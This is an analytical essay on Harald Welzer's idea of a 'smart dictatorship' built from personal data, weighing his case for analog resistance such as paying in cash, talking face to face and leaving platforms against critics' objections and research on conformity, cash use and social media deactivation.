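# Harald Welzer's call for resistance and analog autonomy against the "smart dictatorship"

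## What is the "smart dictatorship" that Welzer wants people to resist?

"Smart dictatorship" is the German sociologist and social psychologist Harald Welzer's term for control that grows inside a democracy through data that citizens supply themselves, without a coup or open violence. Welzer became known for his research on National Socialism and later turned to climate change, consumption and digital technology. In *Die smarte Diktatur* ("The Smart Dictatorship", 2016), he argued that this new type of dictatorship was taking shape and that freedom would end if people did not fight it. The last chapter is about resistance.

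Much of Welzer's historical work deals with perpetrators. In *Täter* (2005) he asked how ordinary men become mass murderers, and for *Soldaten* (2011) he and the historian Sönke Neitzel studied secret transcripts of German prisoners of war. He also helped study how people hid and rescued the persecuted under the Nazis, and he met some of the survivors. In 2012 he became professor of transformation design at the University of Flensburg. He co-founded and directs FUTURZWEI, a foundation that collects stories of people who already run a business or cooperative more sustainably. The biographical note in his *Deutschland als Zukunft von gestern* also lists a seat on the German government's Council for Sustainable Development.

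### How the control is supposed to work

Users hand over some data on purpose, when they post on Facebook or upload a profile photo, and other data without noticing. Welzer described how this became a business in LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *Vom Follower zum mündigen Bürger* (2021), a filmed conversation with Stefan Brink, then the data protection commissioner of that German state. Google began with a harmless search engine, Welzer said, and expected to earn money from advertisements, much as a magazine does. Then the company realized that its visitors were giving it far more than it gave them. He called the idea brilliant and terrible, because from then on people who used a "free" service were giving themselves in exchange.

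The state soon wants some of this information too. Welzer told Brink that security agencies have a built-in tendency to overstep their limits, since one can never know enough about people. His example was the spyware Pegasus. The public learned that it had been used to spy on politicians, and about three weeks later that the German security authorities had ordered it too. Asked whether companies or the state threatened privacy more, Welzer declined to choose.

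Welzer thinks democracy cannot work without privacy. He argues that citizens need somewhere to organise a party or agree on an alliance before everyone can watch, and that businesses cannot compete if rivals learn of their every idea at once. Meixner's lecture on networked technology, *Total vernetzt*, quotes the book, where Welzer calls privacy "the central obstacle" to total rule because people who keep a space nobody else can enter are never completely controllable. Welzer also says that nobody today knows what others know about them.

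Welzer then makes the claim that gives the book its title, that the political system changes although the regime does not. *Das Zerstörungspotenzial von Big Data und Künstlicher Intelligenz für die Demokratie* (Hesse, 2020), a sympathetic summary by a computer scientist in Munich, quotes his formula that the dissolution of democracy takes place "within the framework of democracy". Welzer compares the result to the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century design for a prison in which a guard can watch every inmate from a single point. In the smart dictatorship, however, the people being watched supply the information themselves.

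Welzer ties all this to hyperconsumption, his word for buying far beyond need. In his account, companies use what they know about people to sell them more, more consumption takes more energy and raw material, the search for cheap resources produces inequality and conflict, and governments answer conflict with more surveillance. He asserts this long chain in a single sentence in the book's opening pages, without showing how strong each link is.

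Brink, whose office deals with complaints about data collection, did not dispute that companies and agencies collect too much. But this doesn't show that democracy is dissolving. Welzer would also have to show that elections, courts or parliaments had lost power because of data collection. He instead describes "neo-feudalism", in which power shifts from states to markets and technology companies. Hesse accepts the description but attributes the shift to economic neoliberalism, whose effects he says include privatisation, deregulation and financial crises, most of which could have happened without smartphones.

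One of Welzer's own examples shows the same gap. Justine Sacco, a communications director, tweeted a joke about AIDS and being white before boarding an eleven-hour flight from London to Cape Town. By the time she landed, she was the most discussed person on Twitter and strangers had gone to the airport to photograph her. Her employer, which had already condemned the tweet publicly, later fired her. The story shows how frighteningly fast a crowd can destroy someone's life, but no government or company planned the attack or ordered it. That makes it an odd illustration of a dictatorship, unless the word covers any severe social pressure.

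### The comparison with classical totalitarianism

Welzer had already contrasted "digital totalitarianism" with older regimes in an interview from about 2014, before the book. Familiar political totalitarianism begins with a revolution or a change of regime, has uniforms, marches, liturgies and programmes, and uses massive violence. Its secret police must work hard to gather information before anyone can use it against people. In the digital kind, Welzer said, users of social networks supply the information themselves, and others only have to "harvest" it. It also spreads in peaceful coexistence with the existing state instead of overthrowing it, which he thought made it so hard to grasp.

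Welzer granted that the "new man" proclaimed by the Russian Revolution at least contained the idea of a person freed from servitude, whereas Silicon Valley offers more convenience to people whose lives are already very convenient. A wristband that counts steps helps its wearer function better within the existing system, and Welzer found this a feeble reason to give up one's self-determination.

In the book, Welzer turned the point about uniforms into a warning. People know how to oppose neo-Nazis or Islamic State killers because they can see that these are enemies. The new opponents of freedom go to the same clubs as everyone else and say in a friendly way that they want to improve the world. He likens them to party guests whom everybody assumes somebody else invited.

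The comparison describes the differences well, but it is a much weaker reason to put the two in one category. Without the seizure of power, the violence and the ideology, what remains of totalitarianism is the loss of privacy. Welzer seems to accept this, since he told Brink that a society without privacy is no longer a democracy but a totalitarian system. Readers who think terror defined Hitler's and Stalin's rule will disagree.

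### Nobody could hide today

Welzer's main argument for resistance comes from his research on rescue. He told Brink that he wrote *Die smarte Diktatur* because of a dreadful thought he had during that work. The people he had met, whom others had hidden or smuggled out of the country, would have had no chance of surviving today. Survival under persecution depends on conspiracy and secrecy, and he believes neither still exists. He dedicated the book to the memory of Cioma Schönhaus, a Jewish graphic artist who forged identity papers in wartime Berlin and escaped to Switzerland.

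Welzer argues that even in Nazi Germany, a largely conformist society under violent control, helpers saved thousands of people because they could hide them. Hiding works only if the persecutor does not know where a person is, who their friends are and who might take them in. Companies and agencies now routinely record such things, while nothing is dangerous yet, and a regime that came to power later would inherit the records. By then it would be too late to organise, because resistance under a fully established totalitarian system itself requires privacy. Welzer therefore concludes that people must resist beforehand, while they can still pay and talk without leaving a digital trace.

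I̶t is a good argument about timing.

The rescue case shows why surveillance is a concern even in a state under the rule of law, because data outlast governments and nobody can take them back once a government turns hostile. Welzer says he long believed the usual reply to this concern, that such a state will not abuse what it knows.

Welzer said in the earlier interview that nobody would escape, but the argument does not establish this. It is a prediction that he supports with a thought experiment, and he recommends Andreas Eschbach's novel *NSA*, in which the Nazis already have the internet, for the same purpose. Ecker (2017), in *Harald Welzer*, a review for the journal of the Austrian librarians' association, points out that data often vanish or become unreadable, that automated scoring often leads to false conclusions, and that technical surveillance does not deliver the results its users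 want. False conclusions would hardly help someone on the run, but a system that makes many mistakes does not detect everything. Ecker agrees with the more modest claim that the gaps people found even under Hitler and Stalin have become harder to find. This is enough for Welzer's purpose, because it gives people good reason to protect the hiding places that remain.

The argument also doesn't show that a dictatorship exists now. Welzer describes what a persecuting regime could do with the data, so his argument depends on such a regime coming to power. China, which he mentioned to Brink as a place where digital technology perfects total control, had an authoritarian government before it had the technology. It is evidence that data make a dictatorship stronger, but not that they turn a democracy into one.

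### Why people go along with it

Welzer uses the term self-incapacitation (*Selbstentmündigung*) for what people do when they voluntarily hand over their data and let devices and companies make their decisions in return for convenience. The German term alludes to *Entmündigung*, a former procedure by which a court declared an adult unfit to manage their own affairs, but in Welzer's usage people give up that control themselves.

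Welzer thinks control attracts people because freedom is tiring. A free person has to decide, plan, organise and work out what sort of person to be. He says people who cope well with this, such as intellectuals, find freedom a relief, but for many others it is always also an imposition. He takes the idea from the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm, who argued in *Escape from Freedom* (1941) that not everyone wants to be free, and from the political theorist Hannah Arendt, whom he credits with seeing that freedom is a burden because it makes people responsible for what they do. Fromm was writing about the appeal of fascism, but Welzer applies the idea to a moderator he met, whose watch showed each morning that he had slept better than 94 percent of other people.

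But Welzer admitted that the theory could not explain every case psychologically. He said in the earlier interview that someone who lets a phone order sausage before he is even hungry wants total tutelage, not just relief, and that he could no longer explain this.

A plainer explanation came up in the conversation with Brink. Brink remarked that he never hears "I have nothing to hide" from employees who suspect that the boss is reading their e-mails. They complain and send his office the evidence. Welzer replied that the balance of power is clear at work, whereas a person using a platform sees only a diffuse space and wonders what Google could possibly do to them. On this account, people defend themselves when they can see who has power over them, and there is no need to assume a secret longing for submission. The explanation is incomplete, because staff in Welzer's own small study of work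 during the pandemic hardly mentioned surveillance, but it fits ordinary behaviour better than Fromm's does.

It is also unclear how voluntary any of this is. Ecker notes that no Austrian law obliges anyone to own a computer or a mobile phone, but that in practice more and more things require one. Banks charge high fees for doing business the old way. To the extent that she is right, calling this "self-incapacitation" blames people for a choice that others have largely made for them.

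### Is "dictatorship" the right word?

Welzer was not alone in using the word "dictatorship". In *Digitale Demokratie statt Datendiktatur*, an appeal by nine experts, Helbing, Frey and colleagues warned of a "data dictatorship" in which algorithms steer citizens by remote control.

Ecker's main complaint is that little of this is new. She writes that smart dictatorships existed inside democracies before information technology, because such means of pressure do not depend on any particular technology. But she also says that bullies once had to appear in person, and that secret services once needed a great deal of staff and money to learn what they can now get with little effort. This partly answers her complaint, because there will be far more of this pressure when it is so much easier to apply. Her objection is stronger against the word "dictatorship". If pressure of this sort has always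 existed in democracies, calling it dictatorship leaves no separate word for actual dictatorships. She also thinks Welzer goes much too far, above all at the end of the book, in treating everything analog as good and everything digital as bad. An online group, for example, can be a lifeline for someone who cannot travel to a self-help meeting.

Welzer's other statements make the same difficulty worse. The book opens with a story from his last year at school, when he backed his car into the path of a taxi. The taxi's passenger called him and his anti-nuclear friends left-wing nutcases, and a policeman ordered the man to stop insulting respectable citizens. Welzer tells the story to show that freedom needs a state to guarantee it. In March 2017, as natur (2017) records, he published another book in defence of the open society. In INDES's *Man muss sich angegriffen fühlen* (2017), an interview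 in a German political journal, he dismissed talk of "courageous citizens" as nonsense, because resistance in an open society requires little sacrifice. Courage, he said, is for authoritarian societies. These statements conflict with his claim that Germans are losing their freedom to a dictatorship, and the most charitable reading is that he meant that claim as a forecast.

In September 2021, Brink's colleague Clarissa Henning reminded Welzer that his book had described an information-based totalitarianism as already present, and asked him to explain. Welzer told LfDI Baden-Württemberg that he would perhaps no longer put it so dramatically and was "far from" saying that Germans lived in a totalitarian society. He said the book's argument was in places "not very differentiated" and that he had aimed to make the potential danger clear.

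Welzer no longer claimed that democracy had already been hollowed out from within, but he still held that it could be, and that it might be a mistake to feel safe just because the regime had not changed. He also still objected that companies had appropriated personal data without anyone giving them the right. He now described a transformation that nobody was steering, and added that societies normally need time to catch up with a new problem, as they did with ecology.

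Welzer had his own reason to drop the alarmist tone. Earlier in the same conversation, he explained that he had helped found FUTURZWEI because environmentalists had been warning and admonishing for fifty years and people had stopped listening. The same criticism could be made of a book that announces the end of freedom in its first chapter.

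## How does the call for resistance grow out of "Selbst denken"?

Welzer called for resistance three years before he wrote about a smart dictatorship. *Selbst denken* ("Thinking for Yourself", 2013), subtitled "A Guide to Resistance", is mostly about a way of life that uses up soil, water and fish faster than they can recover. But in the opening pages of *Penser par soi-même* (2016), the authorised French translation, Welzer already mentions Google and Facebook and argues that persecuted people could no longer hide. He was more careful about the present in that book. He saw an enormous potential for destroying people's social ties, but did not think that anything had destroyed them yet.

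### Why thinking for oneself is not enough

The title refers to Immanuel Kant, who in 1784 defined enlightenment as people's way out of their self-inflicted immaturity and told them to use their own minds. Welzer accepts this demand but thinks it is no longer enough, because society is heading in the wrong direction and somebody has to act to change it. He also thinks people today have more to think against, because two centuries of industrial success have left behind roads, power stations and institutions, as well as what he calls mental infrastructures, expectations so familiar that nobody notices them. One of these is that a life should always grow through more travel, training and experience. Welzer suggests telling friends that one has seen enough of the world and doesn't want to develop further, and watching how they react.

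Arguments hardly change habits like this. Welzer tells of a boy of about ten at a barbecue on the Rhine who dragged a dried-out fir tree onto a fire, watched it smoke and stink, and said, "Sorry, Earth, it had to be done!" The boy knew he was doing something stupid and did it anyway. Welzer writes that he is no different, and that if insight were enough, he would fly much less and have no car in his garage. He concludes that people have to start behaving differently and their values will follow, since new values do not produce new behaviour.

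Welzer has no patience with people who say they have no choice. He writes that Germany has no war, despot or earthquake, and he finds the excuse arrogant from people whose education, income and freedom are staggering by world standards. He thinks they also insult themselves by claiming to be too stupid and incapable to do anything.

This fits poorly with the boy and the fir tree. Welzer blames readers for saying they can't act otherwise, yet he also explains that they are unaware of most of what they perceive, think and do. Both can be true, since a habit can be hard to break but not impossible. But then the excuse is sometimes partly right, and his scorn is fairer when aimed at the weekend flight or the sixth television than at the smartphone that a bank or an employer more or less requires.

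### How consumption becomes "totalitarian"

Welzer argues that consumerism works against independent thought, and he calls it totalitarian. He argues that the Nazis and Stalin drew their power from destroying the existing relations between people. The Nazis divided society into those who belonged and those who did not, and Stalin's regime kept changing what counted as a crime, so that nobody could trust anybody. Welzer believes that the market now also tries to break up whatever does not submit to it. He therefore sees friendships and families, in which people do not treat each other as means to an end, as sources of resistance.

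The market does this without force, by offering people everything they think they want. He says the user becomes the product, meaning that companies not only sell personal data but also produce a person who keeps having new wants, most of which that person would never have thought of a short while ago. He quotes a Harley-Davidson marketer who said customers buy a way of life and get the motorcycle as an extra. By his figures, seven in ten American households own an electric drill and use it for thirteen minutes in total.

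Welzer's sharpest example is the Formula 1 race in Bahrain on 22 April 2012. Sebastian Vettel won it while the police were beating protesters outside, and afterwards he sent greetings to his pit crew and his sick grandmother. Welzer sees two ideas of freedom in the scene, the freedom to shape one's own life and the freedom to buy. He worries that people in rich countries are giving up the first for the second without noticing.

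That worry is reasonable, but "totalitarian" doesn't fit shopping or social networks well, since Welzer himself says that nobody forces anyone to take part.

### From one purchase to the next

In *Die smarte Diktatur*, Welzer combined this criticism of consumption with his criticism of surveillance. He complains that people treat climate change, inequality, digitalisation and terrorism as separate matters, and his chain of causes begins and ends with companies using what they know about people to sell them more. The publisher's blurb goes further and calls consumption and surveillance "identical".

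Welzer states the chain only in general terms, but the capsule coffee machine, which he had already mocked in 2013, shows how it could work. Coffee in capsules costs about 60 euros a kilo, and Germans bought more than a million of the machines in 2011. If someone orders one online, the shop records their name, address, means of payment and the date. Every refill adds to the record. The shop can estimate how much coffee the household drinks from how quickly the capsules run out, and send a reminder just before the last box is empty, together with an offer for a milk frother. If the same household then starts ordering nappies, the shop can advertise BabyNes, a machine for preparing baby bottles that Welzer also ridicules, and start a second record if the household buys one.

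A purchase does produce data that help somebody sell the next thing. But the example can't show that the household buys more overall, because it might have bought the frother from another shop anyway. Welzer needs to show that people buy more, since the damage to the planet depends on total consumption, not on which company gets the order.

Welzer's own history of consumption weakens his argument here. In *Selbst denken* he explains that consumer credit, which spread in the United States in the 1920s and in Western Europe in the 1950s, removed the wait between wanting a thing and having it. He also notes that the Austin Mini grew from 617 kilograms to as much as 1,380 over forty years. Most of this happened before any company could track its customers online, so personal data did not create hyperconsumption, though they may well speed it up.

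Calling consumption and surveillance "identical" is too strong for another reason. A person who pays cash at a market stall consumes without leaving a record, and a security agency that reads someone's e-mails isn't selling anything. Welzer's claim in one of the book's section headings, that consumption is the gateway to surveillance, is much easier to defend.

### Twelve rules

*Selbst denken* ends with twelve rules for successful resistance. Welzer begins by claiming that everything could be different and that it is up to the reader to get things moving. Readers should therefore take themselves seriously, stop agreeing, and resist whenever they disagree. He says they have enormous room for action and should widen it wherever they are and have influence. They should form alliances and expect setbacks, above all from themselves. But he adds that nobody is responsible for the whole Earth,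 and that how people resist depends on what they can do and what they enjoy doing.

Several of Welzer's rules fit digital life well, although he doesn't mention data in any of them. "Stop agreeing" applies almost literally on a phone, where people press a consent button just to close a window. What it means to start where one has influence depends on a person's position, since a head teacher can decide which software a school uses but a pupil can't. Alliances matter a great deal because a messaging service is useless to someone whose friends all use another one. The warning about setbacks is more reassuring than it sounds, because it treats deleting an app and reinstalling it a week later as normal.

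Welzer thinks change becomes possible when three to five percent of every group start to act differently, and he does not expect a majority to follow the rules. The groups he names are company boards, heads of state, teachers, police officers, caretakers and the unemployed. These minorities can then help each other. A citizens' initiative that wants its own energy supply needs a sympathetic town council, and a car-sharing scheme needs a politician who will give shared cars the better parking spaces.

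Welzer cites no evidence for the figure, and it seems to suit energy better than data. A village can produce its own electricity whatever the next village does. But if five percent of users leave a social network, they lose touch with the other ninety-five percent, who may hardly notice.

### Seeing and stretching one's room for action

Welzer explained the idea behind the sixth and seventh rules more fully in his 2017 interview with INDES. Room for action (*Handlungsspielraum*) means the choices a person has in a given situation, and he said that there is nearly always some. People who resist differ from others in their ability to see it. They notice that a rule can be questioned or that a habit has outlived its reason, and they test how far they can go. He said that schools should teach this but are built to do the opposite. He thought that people's sense of their own room for action was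 shrinking again. For example, many feel lost if they leave home without a phone but cannot see that this feeling reflects a loss of autonomy.

*Autonomie. Eine Verteidigung* ("Autonomy: A Defence", 2015), which Welzer wrote with the philosopher Michael Pauen, gives a good example. The sample from the book at Onleihe (2016) describes Heini Staudinger, an Austrian shoe manufacturer who pays himself the lowest salary in his company. He financed a warehouse with small loans from customers at four percent interest. The financial regulator called this illegal banking and threatened him with a six-figure penalty, then with prison. Staudinger replied that he would be delighted, since he would finally get some reading done. He lost the case in early 2014. Meanwhile, he had noticed that the owner of Red Bull could deduct a Formula 1 team from his taxes as marketing, so he founded "Formula Z", in which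 toddlers race toy cars, and used the tax advantage to pay the single mothers in his company more.

Staudinger also complicates Welzer's claim that resistance requires little sacrifice in an open society. A six-figure penalty would be a heavy burden for most people, even if their lives are not in danger. Welzer himself writes in *Selbst denken* that the Yes Men, two artists who appear at conferences disguised as business representatives, run "enormous risks", including lawsuits and arrest. His claim holds for someone who pays cash or declines to join a network, but it is much less certain for someone who takes on an institution with lawyers.

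People also need a reason to resist, even when resisting has few consequences for them. Welzer admitted to INDES that resistance is often fiercer in societies where people suffer much more coercion, and he called this demoralising. The pressure in Germany was not great enough, so he wanted people to take things personally and feel attacked. He developed this idea in relation to the New Right, whose followers many well-meaning people wanted to win back by listening to them. Welzer considered this a mistake because the New Right was trying to destroy the majority's way of life, and he thought the majority should feel attacked. He then extended the point to "a false consumer landscape".

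The extension is harder to follow because the employees who complained to Brink's office could feel attacked by a prying boss, while a shopper who feels attacked by the shops has chosen to go there. Welzer saw this difficulty and said that resistance in Germany would also have to be resistance against oneself. He quoted a Green politician's phrase about demonstrating in front of one's own fireplace, and wondered whether such a protest had ever existed.

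### Group pressure and "Autonomie"

*Autonomie* uses conformity to explain why people who have so much room to act use so little of it. According to the publisher's description at BookBeat, Pauen and Welzer base their analysis on their own experiments and research, and conclude that effective counter-strategies can exist only at the social level.

The psychologist Solomon Asch designed the standard experiment on conformity in the 1950s. A participant has the easy task of saying which of several lines is as long as a given one, but the others in the room are confederates of the experimenter and all give the same wrong answer. Franzen and Mader (2023), working independently of Pauen and Welzer, repeated the experiment in *The power of social influence* with 210 participants, each placed in a group with five confederates. The participants gave wrong answers 33 percent of the time. The rate fell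 to 25 percent when Franzen and Mader paid for correct answers, and people conformed 38 percent of the time when the questions were about political statements instead of lines. Intelligence, self-esteem and the need for approval made no convincing difference, and openness was the only personality trait that did.

An experiment in which the group existed only on a screen comes closer to Welzer's subject. *Virtually simulated social pressure influences early visual processing* compared ten highly autonomous people with ten less autonomous ones on a visual task, while recording their brain activity. The less autonomous participants followed the group's wrong opinion in 42 percent of trials and the more autonomous ones in 30 percent. With only ten people in each group, the exact difference means little. Strikingly, though, even people with a strong habit of deciding for themselves went along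 with an obvious mistake almost a third of the time.

These results support the social half of Welzer's programme. If character protects people so poorly, it makes sense to change the groups and incentives around them, as the payments in Bern did. Asch found that participants made far fewer mistakes when one other person in the room gave the right answer, which strongly supports the rule about alliances. But the experiments don't justify the word "only", because participants still gave the right answer about two thirds of the time when everyone else gave a wrong one.

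Pauen and Welzer seem not to have followed their own conclusion. In *Autonomie als Eigenschaft?*, a review in a German journal on genetic engineering and ethics, Achtelik (2016) objects that their closing "rules of defence" address only the individual, although the conditions have to change. She also complains that they never explain how people can tell whether their own decisions are autonomous or conformist, yet treat egg freezing and prenatal testing as plain cases of conformity.

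They did at least raise the problem in the Onleihe sample, which mentions Sarah O., who freely chose to submit to a repressive regime, and Ina K., who risked her life to save someone and would have called it the normal thing to do. The problem matters for the digital case too. Welzer assumes that people who wear a step counter have surrendered to the pressure to optimise themselves. Some have, but others may have thought about it and decided that they want to walk more.

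### Does the programme ask too much of individuals?

Achtelik's objection also applies to *Selbst denken*, in places with more force. Near the end, Welzer tells readers that the business models of oil companies, agribusiness and finance would not exist without them, so everything depends on them, "and only on you". Taken literally, this makes a customer at a petrol pump as responsible as the oil company's board. Welzer's rule that nobody is responsible for the whole Earth conflicts with this, as does his hope for a few percent of heads of state and executives, who have far more room to act than the customer.

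By 2017 Welzer had a better answer. He told INDES that he would not morally blame individuals for buying organic avocados and flying around the world, since everyone does what they can with their circumstances and abilities. But he thought this was not enough as politics. He wanted people to combine lifestyle changes with political demands, and he criticised many of the practical projects he otherwise admires as far too unpolitical. For instance, he wanted people to fight politically against the many market disadvantages that sustainable businesses face. He rejected the idea that every reform must benefit everyone, arguing that social change comes from conflicts that somebody loses. He proposed banning SUVs and pointed out that thirty years earlier nobody could have imagined a ban on smoking in public places.

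This largely answers the objection, but it means giving up the 2013 slogan. If a law can do in a year what millions of shoppers fail to do in a generation, change does not depend only on the reader, and the reader matters much more as a citizen, who can demand such a law, than as a customer. The interview is about climate policy, and Welzer did not say in it what the equivalent of an SUV ban would be for data.

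He also thought that an attractive vision of the future was missing. People living under great injustice can easily picture a fairer world, he told INDES, but in a rich country nobody had described a future so much better than the present that it was worth fighting for. He blamed social scientists, movements and intellectuals for this. *Selbst denken* had made a start with a list that replaced growth with culture and consumption with happiness, but such a list hardly lets anyone imagine living in that world. In *Alles könnte anders sein* ("Everything Could Be Different", 2019) he attempted a fuller picture, a social utopia "for free people", and took the title from the first of his twelve rules.

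Such a picture matters for personalised advertising. The interviewers suggested that learning algorithms now put a price tag on nearly every dream. Welzer agreed that companies do this, but he suspected that it works only as long as people have nothing more attractive to want. He believed that most people dream of a happy relationship or of children rather than of things to buy. He had no data and called this a hypothesis that someone should investigate. He said he would give up on the idea if it turned out that everyone dreamed only of an iPhone.

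## What can one person refuse, and does it help?

Welzer's advice to individuals is modest. They can avoid some services, switch off their phones now and then, pay in cash and talk to people face to face. He gave most of this advice in the interview from about 2014, where he also discussed the poet and essayist Hans Magnus Enzensberger's idea that people should "desynchronise" themselves by switching off their phones and no longer being available all the time. In February 2014 Enzensberger had published ten rules for resisting the digital world in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*. The first was that anyone who owned a mobile phone should throw it away, and many people laughed at him.

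Welzer found the laughter telling. Many people died resisting earlier totalitarian systems, he said, but now people find it unthinkable just to not use something, as if they would die without the number of a pizza service from the internet. He suspected what psychoanalysts call identification with the aggressor: the more someone criticises the digital world, the more firmly its users side with it, until they think the critic is the dangerous one. The problem with this explanation is that it treats every disagreement as a symptom, when a mother who laughs at Enzensberger may simply want the school to be able to reach her.

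### Why cash and conversation are "bridgeheads"

Welzer recommends cash because it leaves no record and so escapes control. The interviewer objected that even wages now arrive by bank transfer. Welzer answered that an employee could surely insist on cash, since no law settled the matter, and asked why he didn't pay for everything in cash himself. Welzer values direct conversation for the same reason he recommends cash.

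He called both of them "bridgeheads" that people must on no account give up while they still exist. A bridgehead is a position an army holds on the far side of a river so that more troops can cross later. Someone who buys bread with coins gains very little privacy today, but helps to preserve a way of paying that a person in hiding may one day need. Once banks had removed the cash machines and shops had got rid of their tills, nobody could restore it alone. Preserving cash for later use is the best reason Welzer gives for acting alone, since every cash payment makes it slightly more worthwhile for a shop to keep accepting cash, although one customer's payments won't decide whether it does.

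In his talk with Welzer for LfDI Baden-Württemberg, Brink described employers who had analysed the messages between their employees to find out who was at the centre of the network and who was at the edge, and then used the result to decide whom to dismiss. He called the analysis technically brilliant and grossly illegal. It could not have captured a chat in the office kitchen, so talking there would have kept a conversation private. But an employee who always preferred the kitchen to e-mail would have looked like an outsider and might have been among the first to be dismissed.

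People also miss talking in person for reasons unrelated to surveillance. In Welzer's small study of work during the pandemic, employees were very happy to stop commuting and have shorter meetings. Even newspaper editors, whom he described as self-important individualists, found that they could work together online. But they all missed the jokes, the irony and other people's facial expressions, so some companies introduced an "analog day". Welzer still expected remote work to last because it saves money, which means someone now has to plan these conversations.

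### Did the forecast of forced digital payment come true?

Welzer predicted in the same interview that within a few years people would have no choice but to pay and book digitally. He was wrong about ordinary shopping in Germany. Nearly ten years later, people there still used cash for 51 percent of their purchases, the Deutsche Bundesbank (2024) found in *Zahlungsverhalten in Deutschland 2023*. The European Central Bank's 2024 study of consumers' payment habits put the share at 52 percent of purchases in shops and similar places across the euro area.

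The trend supports him, however. The Bundesbank's figure for cash use was 74 percent in 2017 and 58 percent in 2021. People also use cash mostly for small purchases, and it made up only 26 percent of spending by value in 2023. Most of the decline was voluntary, because people found cards more convenient or started using them during the pandemic. That fits Welzer's theory of convenience better than his forecast.

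Welzer was nearly right about at least one payment. German households have to pay a broadcasting fee, and the journalist Norbert Häring sued for the right to pay his in cash. In 2022 the Federal Administrative Court decided that the broadcaster could refuse cash except from people who were unable to open a bank account. Häring had an account, so he lost. He can still pay with a paper transfer form, which is hardly digital, but the bank has a record of the payment either way.

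Booking has changed more than paying. Deutsche Bahn, the national railway, began requiring an e-mail address or mobile number even from people buying discounted tickets at the counter. A Frankfurt court stopped this in 2025 after the federation of consumer organisations sued. Since June 2024 the railway has also issued most versions of its discount card only digitally, although customers without a smartphone can print a substitute.

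Digitalcourage, a digital rights association in Bielefeld, calls such cases *Digitalzwang*, or digital compulsion. In May 2024, when the German constitution turned 75, the association started a petition to add a right to live without such compulsion. It wants people to have another way of using basic services, though the railway could keep its app. One person can decline an app only as long as there is still a counter, and keeping the counter open depends more on support from others than on that person's willpower.

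### Sending too much instead of too little

The last chapter of *Die smarte Diktatur* also includes less solemn tactics. Welzer titled one section "Paradoxical intervention: Google? I like it", and in the next he asks for "more data" and promises instructions for causing "system disturbances". In psychotherapy, a paradoxical intervention means telling patients to do on purpose what they want to stop doing, such as telling an insomniac to try to stay awake.

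Other people had already built tools to confuse data collectors with surplus data. In 2006 Daniel Howe and Helen Nissenbaum released TrackMeNot, a browser extension that sends invented queries to search engines to hide the user's real ones. Sai Teja Peddinti and Nitesh Saxena tested it in 2010 and found that a search engine that had some of a user's earlier search history could pick out many of the real queries with standard machine learning. Invented data must therefore resemble the user's real data, which has become harder as the methods for telling them apart have improved.

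Sending companies false data can also hurt the person who does it. In *Harald Welzer*, Ecker points out that companies' profiles of people are often based on wrong data already. Someone who adds more can't control what a lender or an insurer will conclude from it. Nor would the tactic help the people Welzer worries about most. Invented searches don't hide a phone's location, so a fugitive would still have to leave the phone behind. As a protest, surplus data may annoy a company and amuse the sender, but switching the phone off protects more.

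### What happens when people leave a platform

Welzer dislikes the question of whether refusal achieves anything. He complained to INDES that journalists ask every ecovillage and sustainable textile firm what good it does and whether it could work on a larger scale, while nobody asks this of the unsustainable way of life around them. He thinks those who live unsustainably should have to justify themselves. That is a fair complaint about journalists, but anyone who advises people to give something up should be able to say what they will get for it. For social media, there is now good evidence on this.

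The largest experiment took place in the United States before the 2020 election. In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They paid a randomly chosen part of each group to deactivate their accounts for six weeks, while the others deactivated theirs for one week. In a later paper on the same experiment, they reported that people who left for the full six weeks were slightly happier and less anxious and depressed. The improvement was 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram, too small for most people to notice much.

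The political results fit Welzer's argument less well. He wants people to leave the platforms so that they can act as citizens, but deactivation slightly reduced people's political participation on average, mainly because they did less online. It hardly changed how polarised they were or whether they voted. Six weeks is a short time, and someone who quits from conviction may well behave differently from someone who quits for money. Still, the experiment gives no reason to expect that people will automatically spend the time they free up on political work.

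Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel and colleagues (2025) studied why people stay on social media in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. They asked more than a thousand American college students how much they would want to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. If everyone else stayed, the students wanted an average of 59 dollars to leave TikTok and 47 dollars to leave Instagram. But they were willing to pay an average of 28 dollars for a TikTok deactivation that included both them and the other students at their university, and 10 dollars for the same on Instagram.

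Many of the students therefore used a product they would have preferred not to exist. They stayed because anyone who left alone would miss what the others were doing. Students without an account were willing to pay even more to get everyone else off, 67 dollars for TikTok and 39 for Instagram, which suggests that refusing had not freed them from the platforms' effects. Welzer believes that people know about data collection and don't care, but the students who stayed may have cared and still seen no point in leaving first.

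For someone who refuses alone, this is discouraging. They take on all the disadvantages of leaving and change almost nothing for the others. But it also suggests that leaving as a group works better. A school class, a sports club or a family can agree on a date and move to another messaging service together, so nobody in the group loses touch with the rest. This supports the claim in *Autonomie* that counter-strategies have to be social, although a group of twelve is enough for some purposes.

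Neither experiment measured privacy, which is Welzer's own reason for leaving. James Bagrow, Xipei Liu and Lewis Mitchell (2019) came closer in *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*. They analysed more than thirty million Twitter posts by about 14,000 users and their contacts, and estimated how well one could predict what a person would write next. Posts by eight or nine of a person's contacts predicted this about as well as the person's own posts. Everyone they studied was on Twitter, so the result does not prove that a company can predict someone who never joined. Ecker mentions a simpler version of the problem, that other people can put material about someone online without that person knowing. A person who stays away gives the company less, but can't stop friends from uploading an address book or a photograph.

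Refusal still has some use, because it keeps some information out of the record and may leave a person a little more content. Welzer told INDES that it would be hubris to think one could just step out of a system, since much of it is anchored in one's own head. He can reasonably ask for partial refusal, which is enough for his bridgeheads because they survive if enough people use cash regularly, even if nobody uses it for everything.

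### Is analog good and digital bad?

Ecker supports her complaint about Welzer's preference for everything analog with practical examples. Besides people who cannot get to a self-help group, she mentions students with jobs, who would miss a great deal of information without the internet. She also asks whether following his proposals consistently wouldn't force universities to shut down their learning platforms and libraries to bring back the card catalogue.

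She also shows that the two worlds are hard to separate. A customer who orders a book online and pays for it in cash at the shop leaves a record of the order. Another who walks into the same shop and pays through one of the systems Welzer criticises leaves a record of the payment. Someone who wants to leave no trace has to look at each step of a purchase, and can't tell from the word "analog" which step matters.

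Amazon sells *Die smarte Diktatur*. Ecker notes that no author or publisher has to use Amazon, since any good bookshop can order a book, and concludes that Welzer does what he accuses the thoughtless masses of doing. The publisher presumably had more say over distribution than Welzer did, and selling through Amazon doesn't refute anything in the book. But it makes his scorn for people who say they have no choice harder to justify, since a well-known author has more room to act here than most of his readers.

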